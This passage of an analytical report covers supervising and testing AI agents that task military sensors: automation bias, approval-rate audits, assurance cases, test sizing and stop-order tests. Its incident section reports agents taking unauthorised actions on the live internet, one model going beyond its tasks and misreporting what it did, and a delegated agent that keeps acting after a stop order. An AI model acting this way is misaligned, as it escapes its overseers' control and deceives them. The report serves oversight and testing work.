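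Research on today's agents is newer and mostly civilian. Richard and colleagues cite 2026 studies suggesting that people who oversee software and web agents rely on rules of thumb and check selectively, because the agents act too quickly for them to inspect everything. Selective checking is sensible if the officer picks the right things to check, which on the coast means the few drone movements that night that left something important unwatched.

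### Following bad advice and rejecting good advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine more than its reliability justifies. People may follow its bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because it raised no alarm (an error of omission). Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

In the largest military experiment on this subject, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults from the general public in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice that they believed came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The advice was right or wrong at random, and most participants could change their answer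 after receiving it.

People with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed their answer after 20% of the algorithm's recommendations. The rate was 25% among people with a moderate background and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. However, a changed answer is not necessarily a mistake, because some of the advice was correct. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 out of five practice aircraft right, barely better than guessing, so most had little basis for judging any advice. They changed their answers more often when told that the adviser had undergone extensive testing. This is reasonable, but it means that a certificate of reliability can also make people more likely to accept bad advice.

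Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin later gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026). They compared the cadets with 702 members of the original public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9% of cases, compared with 9.0% for the public. Counting only the rounds in which the advice was wrong, the rates were 8.3% and 18.2% after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

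This is encouraging, but it does not prove that military training caused the difference. The cadets knew more about AI and identified 77% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. The analysis adjusts for both of these differences, but it cannot adjust for everything else that distinguishes a West Point cadet from other students. The public also took the test in 2022, before chatbots were common, while the cadets took it in 2025.

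Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, far more often than they followed bad advice. This figure is probably a poor measure of how often people distrusted the algorithm. About half the advice was correct, so 45% of all cases would mean that people rejected roughly nine in ten pieces of correct advice. The count seems to include people who had the right answer from the start and kept it.

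The experiment could not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice, and those who received none moved on to the next round. Those errors may matter more for the coastal officer, because if the agent never mentions the fishing boat's transponder signal, the officer has no bad advice to reject.

Accidents with air defence systems show that operators can rely on automation too much or too little. In 2003, failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and friend-or-foe identification contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn describe these as a cascade of human and machine errors, made worse by an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. Where automation is the default, a crew that accepts a false identification is doing what its organisation normally expects, so teaching each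 operator to be more sceptical would not be enough to fix the problem.

The crew of the American warship USS Vincennes made the opposite mistake in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. Telling officers to be wary of the agent might prevent an accident like those of 2003 but make one like that of 1988 more likely. Officers need a way to check the agent's individual claims, such as a sensor record that did not pass through the agent.

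### What the Air Force experiments measured

Trained military personnel have worked with AI tools in DASH, a series of US Air Force experiments that led to MASH. In the second experiment, in July 2025, software recommended which weapon to use against a given target. The US Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and was about as accurate as people. Two suppliers' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour.

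That is about 300 options for each problem. At ten seconds per option, an officer would need almost 17 hours to review what one tool produces in an hour. In practice, the officer would read only the first few options, so their ranking would largely determine the choice.

The tools also made mistakes. Major General Robert Claude, the Space Force's representative on the project, said that some plans left out important factors. One proposed infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*. Claude expects a human to remain in the loop for the foreseeable future to check that plans will work. Someone who knows the weapon and the forecast could easily catch the infrared mistake when reading one plan, but might miss it when skimming 300.

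In the third experiment, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes to devise courses of action, 48% of which were viable (Henley, 2026, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*). The tools took less than a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable.

Ohlund explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) that the test's organisers had deliberately put the human operators under stress and given them problems outside their normal training. Both the people and the software received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material, which the people tended to forget. The supplier of the best tool had reformatted all of it beforehand so that its software could use it. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

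DASH is therefore reasonable evidence that software can help trained people to plan quickly, but much weaker evidence about supervision. The published results compare the quality of plans, and do not show how many bad plans the operators noticed or how quickly they could stop one under way. Henley also reports that the operators' trust in the tools grew during the experiment. One lieutenant said her trust had increased because some of the output was "about 80% solutions". That would be a healthy attitude if she kept checking for what was wrong or missing. But the organisers saw no hallucinations (false or irrelevant output) in those two weeks, so operators had no practice in catching them.

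Later events have not filled this gap. Analysis of the MASH data was still under way in July, when Host (2026) reported on it in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* reports that researchers collected data on operators' workload at the latest DASH event. The official leading that work said that a well-designed team of people and machines can free up an operator's attention. A commander would find it more useful to know what operators do with that attention, and whether they notice more of the software's mistakes, than to see another comparison of speed.

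### Giving the officer fewer and better decisions

The most direct remedy is to ask for fewer approvals and choose them carefully. If the coastal limits let the agent make 108 of its 120 hourly changes without approval, the officer spends 18 minutes of each hour checking the other 12, and the average wait falls to about 20 seconds.

Some experimental evidence supports keeping people in charge of the most important step. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), a computer located and identified targets while the pilot kept control of releasing the weapon. Pilots responded faster to a monitoring task with this arrangement than when the computer did everything. One experiment with pilots is modest evidence for officers who manage sensors, but it agrees with the wider finding that people stay more alert when they still choose actions.

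The drawback is that nobody checks the other 108 changes beforehand. A supervisor could spot a bad pattern more easily from a summary every 15 minutes, showing which areas have gone unwatched longest, than from 27 separate messages. But the supervisor would see the pattern only after the changes had been made, so this remedy depends on correctly identifying which actions are easy to reverse.

The requests themselves should show what the force would give up. A message that the drone is moving to a new contact describes what the agent wants, but leaves out the ferry. A better request might look like this:

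| What the officer sees | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The drone would leave the shipping lane for 10 minutes | Checker's calculation |
| A ferry enters the lane in 25 minutes | Shipping schedule |
| Radar contact at 2:04 a.m., heading for the port | Radar record |
| Fishing boat's transponder at the same spot at 1:44 a.m. | Transponder record |
| The contact is probably a small warship | Agent's inference |

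Ordinary software outside the agent assembles every line except the last, so the transponder signal appears even if the agent considers it irrelevant. The table also separates observations from inferences, which the agent may otherwise mix. The agent could mislabel its own guesses, so it is safer to treat anything that has passed through the language model as an inference and link it to the original record. This will sometimes label an accurate summary as an inference, but the officer can check it against the record.

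Richard and colleagues find that making a system's workings visible tends to improve people's awareness and performance, but that some designs add to their mental workload. Explanations can also increase overreliance when they are hard to follow or only make an answer sound more plausible. A short list of the move's consequences is therefore a better use of the officer's 90 seconds than a paragraph from the agent arguing for it.

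Changing supervisors regularly should help with fatigue, but none of the experiments described here tested it for agents that task sensors. Each new officer also has to work out what the agent has been doing, and may miss something in the meantime. If the two officers overlap for ten minutes, the outgoing one can explain which of the agent's decisions seemed doubtful. The commander could also have officers alternate between supervising the agent and directing some of the sensors by hand. This would take more staff time, but officers who still choose where to point a camera are more likely to notice when the agent chooses badly, and to be able to take over.

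### What an approval rate can reveal

Suppose an officer approves 97% of the agent's requests. The agent may be so good that few requests deserve refusal, or the officer may have stopped reading them. Richard and colleagues observe that approval rates rise both as a system becomes more reliable and as approving becomes routine. The rate alone cannot distinguish between the two. In each of these invented cases, the agent makes 1,000 requests and the officer rejects 30:

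| Case | Bad requests | Bad ones rejected | Bad ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good agent, attentive officer | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Good agent, officer rejecting at random | 30 | About 1 | About 29 |
| Poor agent, officer catching only obvious errors | 200 | 30 | 170 |

Richard and colleagues say that once people approve nearly everything, the system has in effect taken over the decision. That is true in the second case and largely true in the third. In the first, the officer still decides, because they would have refused a bad request.

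Somebody has to find out which approvals were mistakes to tell the cases apart. A reviewer could take 100 of the 970 approved requests at random and compare each with the sensor records and what happened afterwards. The reviewer would find no bad approvals in the first case, and on average about three in the second and 17 or 18 in the third. In the second case, the sample would include no bad approvals only about 4% of the time.

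Some warning signs appear without such a review. If a request takes 30 seconds to read and the log shows that the officer usually approves it in four, the officer is not reading it. A higher approval rate at busy times is another sign. If the officer approves 90% of requests on quiet nights and 99% when requests come three times as fast, the officer has probably stopped checking, because the agent is unlikely to make better requests at busy times.

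The commander can also plant bad requests during exercises, with the checker set to block them if the officer approves. An officer who catches 90% of bad requests would reject 29 in a row less than 5% of the time, so rejecting all 29 is good evidence of a catch rate above 90%. However, officers who know that an exercise contains planted errors will check more carefully than they would on a routine night shift, so the planted requests should be rare and as plausible as the agent's real mistakes.

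Richard and colleagues recommend recording every rejection and the reason for it. The reasons can reveal a pattern, such as five officers on different nights refusing to move the drone because a ferry was due. Either the agent is misreading the shipping schedule or the commander has set the limit in the wrong place, and an engineer can find out which. The reviewer should also check how the rejections turned out, because an officer who refuses good requests may leave a real threat unexamined.

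If the form takes one click to approve but a written paragraph to refuse, a tired officer has another reason to approve, besides the fear of being blamed for overruling the software. Both answers should take the same effort at the time, perhaps one click and a choice from a short list of reasons. The officer can add the details of a refusal at the end of the watch.

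## Testing the agent and reviewing its permission in service

Planted requests test the watch officer, but the commander also needs evidence about the agent, because her limits let it move the drone without asking anyone. Suppose the supplier reports that the agent handled 300 simulated contacts and never moved the drone against her priorities. That result is useful only if she has good reason to expect the agent to behave the same way at sea.

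### Claims, evidence and argument

Engineers set out such reasons in an assurance case, which has three parts:

- **The claim** states what must be true for the system to be acceptable, such as "the agent follows the commander's priorities when it moves the drone".
- **The evidence** is what testers have observed, such as the 300 simulated contacts.
- **The argument** explains why behaviour under test conditions predicts behaviour in the field.

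Here the argument might be that the simulated contacts resemble real ones, that the agent at sea is the same as the one in the simulator, and that somebody judged each run correctly. If any of these is false, the commander may learn little about her own coast from the 300 results. Richard and colleagues warn that claims and evidence without a sound argument look like assurance, because the test programme has met all its formal requirements.

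They examined this argument for agents in command and control. They screened 26 public documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, extracted 240 testing practices, and interviewed about a dozen specialists in July and August 2026. They then identified eight assumptions about the system under test that the practices depend on, and they conclude that agents weaken all eight.

That conclusion comes from reasoning about agents and test methods, not from tests of real systems. Classified programmes may have solved problems that the public documents leave open, and the researchers drew their interviewees from personal contacts. The study gives good reasons to doubt the usual argument but does not measure how often it fails. One of the eight assumptions is that a person can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues did not assess whether testers could show this for agents, because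 that would require research on human operators.

### Four assumptions that matter on the coast

Testers normally choose what a system receives, but an agent that can look up records chooses some of its own inputs. To find out how haze affects the agent, testers could simulate the same contact on clear and hazy nights. If the agent consulted the transponder records only on hazy nights and then behaved differently, the testers could not easily tell whether the haze or the extra records made the difference. A language model may also treat retrieved text as an instruction, so checking a report's format does not show that it is safe for the agent to read.

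**Repeatable behaviour.** If an agent's behaviour varies, one successful run is weak evidence of how it will perform. Richard and colleagues cite research in which seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents reported effects smaller than the ordinary variation between runs. Unless a supplier has run both versions many times, its claim that a new version handles the drone better may be based on a lucky run.

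**Evidence that stays current.** An agent with a memory can start behaving differently without anyone modifying the system, yet testers usually treat results as valid until somebody does. After three weeks of false alarms near a reef, the coastal agent might store a note that contacts there are harmless. It would then be less likely to investigate a real boat near the reef, but nothing would prompt a new test because the software version would be the same. Clearing the memory every night would return the agent to the state the testers examined, but would also erase what it needs to brief the next watch.

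Testers judge a system against a goal they set beforehand, but the commander wants the agent to change its priorities when the situation changes. A test that failed the agent for every change would be useless, so the testers have to separate justified changes from mistakes.

### Two reasons for the same move

If the drone turns north at 2:20 a.m., a patrol may have reported a boat there five minutes earlier, or the agent may have taken an order to protect the port to mean watching whatever is nearest to it. The watch officer cannot tell these apart by watching the drone, and its log shows the same coordinates either way. Other records might help:

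| Record | If new intelligence prompted the move | If the agent misread its orders |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received, with source and time | A relevant report arrived before the move | No relevant report arrived in time |
| The agent's restatement of its orders, saved before it acted | It matches the order in force | It changes or omits part of the order |
| Items the agent read from memory | They agree with current orders | They include an old guess or an expired order |
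| Messages between agents | They pass on the report and its source | They contain a summary that altered the order |

Software outside the agent should save and time-stamp these records, so that the agent cannot produce a convincing restatement afterwards.

The records show what information the agent had, but not which part of it caused the move. The patrol's report might have arrived in time and made no difference. Engineers can investigate by replaying the recorded inputs with one item removed. In an invented example, the agent sends the drone north in 18 of 20 replays with the report and in three of 20 without it, so the report explains most of the decision. If the figures were 18 and 17, the engineers should test another item, perhaps the note about the reef.

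Replay can reproduce only what somebody recorded, and Richard and colleagues find that designers rarely record where each item in an agent's memory came from. Replay also works best for the first decision that changes, because once the agent sends the drone south instead of north, the recorded pictures from the north are no use for testing its later decisions.

Even if the report did prompt the move, the move could still be wrong, because the commander may care more about the ferry than about the boat. Somebody who knows her intent has to compare the two.

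### What 300 clean runs can show

Suppose that each of the supplier's 300 runs tested one retasking, that the runs were independent, and that a violation means moving the drone against the commander's priorities. If the true violation rate is p, the probability of seeing no violations is (1 − p)^300. At a rate of 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so an agent that violates the commander's priorities once per 100 retaskings would still pass the test about one time in 20. The testers can rule out only rates above about 1% with 95% confidence.

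The true rate may be much lower, but the test cannot show that. If the agent makes 200 retaskings a day, a rate of 1% means two violations a day. Longer tests can rule out lower rates:

| Independent runs with no violations | Highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Violations at 200 retaskings a day |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | Two a day |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | One every five days |
| 18,000 | 0.017% | About one a month |

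At ten minutes a run, 18,000 runs would take 125 days on one simulator. More simulators would shorten this, but somebody would still have to judge the results. If an officer needed five minutes for each run, the reviews would take 1,500 hours.

Testers could have another language model judge the agent's runs. In the first benchmark that compared such judges with expert annotations, none performed well on every type of task. Richard and colleagues also cite a study in which changing an agent's written reasoning, but not its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. They consider these judges better suited to exploring and sorting results than to certifying a system. A model could pick out suspicious runs for officers to examine, provided the officers also checked a random sample of the rest.

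The figures in the table also hold only if the runs are independent. Suppose the testers wrote 30 scenarios and ran each one ten times, and the agent always did the same thing in the same scenario. The 300 runs would then provide no more information than 30, and the highest plausible rate would be about 9.5%, or 19 violations a day.

The agent's memory creates a similar problem. If it carries over from one run to the next, what the agent learns in the first run can affect the other 299. Clearing the memory between runs prevents this, but then every run tests the agent as it would be on its first day of service. Starting each run with a memory copied from a different night at sea would be better, although these memories may share some mistakes.

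Because each of the agent's steps builds on earlier ones, violations may come in clusters. If the agent decides early in the night that a harmless contact is hostile, it might misdirect the drone 40 times before dawn. An average of two violations a day could then mean 19 days with none and one with 40. A test made up of separate decisions would never include such a night, so testers need to simulate whole nights and count each as one run. Even after 300 simulated nights without a bad one, the chance of a bad night could plausibly still be 1%, or three or four a year.

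### Agents that exceeded their authority in 2026

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents on a cybersecurity challenge. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Some of the 19 actions were directed at real people. The most serious attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

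AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task appear impossible within the agent's scope. But some agents exceeded their scope even with correct instructions. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely such behaviour is under other conditions.

The overall rate of 8% is also misleading, because nine of the 10 runs with such actions were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5. The other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the remaining 44 runs had none. The runs were also not all independent, because some agents found and reused material that an earlier one had left online.

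A violation rate is of little use without a description of the test. *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs and found three in which a model gained unauthorised access to real organisations. That is about one run in 47,000, compared with one in 12 at AISI. The gap does not show that Anthropic's agents behaved better, because its test environment was supposed to have no internet access and the two organisations were counting different things.

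In September, OpenAI shelved the release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back, and in some tests did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within users' limits. OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and the company's head of safety systems said it was hard to balance persistence against staying in scope.

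That trade-off applies on the coast, where a commander wants an agent that keeps trying when haze spoils a picture, but such an agent may try the radar next. She also cannot assume that a more capable model will stay within her limits as well as the old one did, or rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

The rates do not transfer to military sensors. The AISI agents had a hacking task, which rewards finding a way round obstacles, and they could reach the open internet. An agent that can send only a few commands through an external checker has far fewer ways to exceed its authority. No public account describes a military sensor agent exceeding its authority, although few accounts exist. Not all the civilian cases are artificial, however. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an opinion article, notes that Anthropic disclosed further unintended actions in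 October, several of which occurred during regular use and had minimal effects.

People may also take too long to notice a problem or to stop it. AISI stopped its tests within an hour of an alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, OpenAI did not know for a week, according to Fortune (2026). In a separate incident on 20 September, an alert came after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. On the coast, the contact would have reached the port in 30 minutes, which is shorter than any of these delays.

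### A test plan

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record of testing cannot support a broad claim that an agent will behave well. They propose ten narrower claims that testers may be able to support as methods improve:

- **Specifying the agent:** it has a defined mission; testers can recognise a bad sequence of steps even if the result looks fine; and software checks important actions against rules before they happen.
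- **Keeping it stable:** testers can separate a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation and trace its cause, and corrections reach everything that depends on the error.
- **Combining agents:** testers re-establish for the group what they showed for each agent, observe the messages between agents, trace failures to their source and detect unexpected group behaviour.

Many of the methods behind these claims come from recent papers, and nobody has validated them in command and control. The claims are still more useful to the commander than a general promise of safety, because a tester can try to prove each one wrong.

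The following is a proposed plan for doing so with the coastal agent. Testers should write down what counts as a pass before they begin and repeat each test on busy and quiet simulated nights.

| Test | What the testers do | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| False sensor data | Add a radar contact that does not exist, or delay a real transponder report | The agent labels the contact unconfirmed and does not request an alert on that evidence alone |
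| Conflicting orders | Order the agent to inspect every contact and to keep the drone over the lane | The agent reports the conflict and leaves the drone in place until a person ranks the orders |
| Lost links | Cut the link before an approval, after it, and while the radar is transmitting | The radar stays off or switches off on time, and no expired command runs when the link returns |
| Several agents together | Run every agent that will be in service, then put a known error into one agent's message | The other agents trace the claim to its source or ask a person before relying on it |

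The conflicting-orders test should include tasks that the agent cannot finish within its permissions, since such tasks may have contributed to the behaviour at AISI. Eurasia Review argues that an agent has failed if it completes a task only by using an unauthorised workaround. If the agent identifies the contact by persuading a technician to switch on the radar, the testers should record a failure even if the identification is correct.

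Testing agents separately is not enough, because two agents that appear safe alone can be unsafe together. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, an attacker obtained unsafe output 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time on its own. That was a deliberate attack on a pair of models, not a test of a command system, but agents can also fail together without an attacker. For example, one agent might plan a patrol on the assumption that the drone is over the lane when another has already sent it north, even though each plan would pass a separate test.

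Testers cannot try every combination of conditions. Ten conditions that are either present or absent, such as haze, jamming or a second agent, make 1,024 combinations. Six carefully chosen combinations include every possible pair of settings for any two conditions. Testing those six works if most failures involve only one or two conditions, but Richard and colleagues say nobody has validated that assumption for agents. Each combination would also need many runs, because the agent's behaviour varies.

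After the simulator, the agent could spend several weeks in the real command post with its commands disconnected. Officers would compare what it proposed with what they did. The trial would expose the agent to real reports and gaps in the data, but not to the consequences of its own choices, because the drone would go where the officers sent it. The commander should therefore begin live use with the actions that are easiest to reverse.

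### An order to stop

The commander's order to reduce every permission to reading and recommending needs its own test. Eurasia Review describes a hypothetical logistics system in which an operator withdraws the software's authority to redirect shipments. The main screen confirms that the system has stopped, so the operator has no reason to suspect that another agent, to which the first had delegated part of the work, is still redirecting shipments through a separate service.

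On the coast, the equivalent might be a route-planning agent, a radar command waiting in a queue, or a task that the agent has passed to a neighbouring command. A test would go as follows:

1. List every process that can act for the agent, and start a task that uses all of them.
2. Have the officer give the order at a busy moment that the agent cannot predict.
3. Use the equipment's own records to find the last command that took effect after the order.
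4. Have each process try to send another command, and check that the equipment refuses it.
5. Repeat the test with one process offline, then reconnect it and check that it does not resume work.
6. Check that nothing starts again until a named person authorises it.

Stopping the agent must not leave equipment in a dangerous state. The commander's defaults for lost communications already give a safe condition for most equipment, so the testers should measure both how long it takes to stop new commands and how long each piece of equipment takes to reach its safe condition.

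An average stopping time can hide a failure. If 19 stops take five seconds each and one takes four minutes, the average is about 17 seconds. A commander who had set a limit of one minute would see an average well within it, although one stop took four times as long as she allowed. Even if all 20 stops succeed, a failure rate of up to about 14% remains plausible, and the testers would need 59 successful stops without a failure to rule out a rate above 5%.

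If the equipment's records are missing, the testers cannot count the stop as a success just because the agent confirmed it. Eurasia Review suggests treating control as unverified in such cases and reducing the system's permissions in proportion. That seems right for a drone with a broken log, which could go back to needing approval for each move. Shutting down every agent on the coast would be excessive.

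An order to stop the agent may also leave false information in place. Suppose the officer stops the agent because a contact was false, and tells the agent this. Richard and colleagues note that in current systems old memories can coexist with corrected ones, and that corrections often fail to reach every agent that has a copy. Before restarting the agent, the testers should check whether any other agent still treats the contact as real.

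### Expiry, retesting and ownership

The end date on the commander's table of limits should depend on the age of the evidence behind it, not on when she signed it. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model usefully gives an evidence cutoff of 20 August 2025. The company finalised the report on 26 October, so readers can see that the evidence was already two months old. Anthropic also published reviews by an internal team and by METR, an independent evaluation organisation.

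Without such a date, a review can come too late. AISI had accepted the risk of giving earlier models open internet access, and acknowledges that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved.

Nobody knows how long evidence about an agent lasts. The commander might start with 30 days for anything the agent does without approval and 90 days for the rest, then adjust these invented periods as she learns how quickly its behaviour changes. Some events should trigger new tests before the date arrives:

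- a new model, tool or agent, or the removal of one
- a wider permission or a different mission
- a violation, or a serious incident involving the same model elsewhere
- missing records
- a lasting change in behaviour

The last trigger needs a fixed baseline. Suppose the agent takes the drone off the lane ten times a night, and that number rises by 2% a week. Software that compares each week with the one before and allows a change of 5% will never raise an alarm, even though the agent will be moving the drone 28 times a night after a year. If the software instead compared each week with the original ten and allowed a change of 25%, it would raise an alarm after 12 weeks.

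Richard and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the agent as certified and regularly giving it a sample of the working agent's inputs. If the two start to make different choices, the working agent's memory has probably changed its behaviour. The change may be an improvement, since the working agent has seen more of the coast. An officer therefore has to judge which choices were better.

Retesting everything after every small update would be expensive, and might encourage a commander to keep an old model with known faults. American regulators face a similar problem with medical devices, and agree with manufacturers in advance on a limited range of changes. A commander could likewise approve a change to the agent's display without a full retest, but she should require one for a replacement language model, because it could change every decision the agent makes.

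A permission could also expire in the middle of a crisis, when the force most needs the agent. A warning two weeks before expiry would help, and the commander could grant one short extension if she gives her reasons in writing. If nobody renews the permission, the agent goes back to only making recommendations. Crews need to practise working this way, because a commander who cannot manage without the agent will renew its permission whatever the evidence shows. An official described to Defense One the difficulty of keeping track of how every agent performs. Automatic expiry helps with this too, because a forgotten agent would lose its authority.

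Some uncertainty will remain after every test. For example, the testers might have been unable to simulate jamming while three agents were working together. They should list such gaps, and a named owner should decide whether to accept them and sign the list. The owner should be senior enough to suspend the agent and pay for more tests. That rules out the watch officer, who would take the blame for gaps they had no power to close. The head of the test team should not be the owner either, because they may be reluctant to report a problem after accepting the risk. When the owner moves to another post, the successor has to review and sign the list, or the permissions that depend on it lapse.
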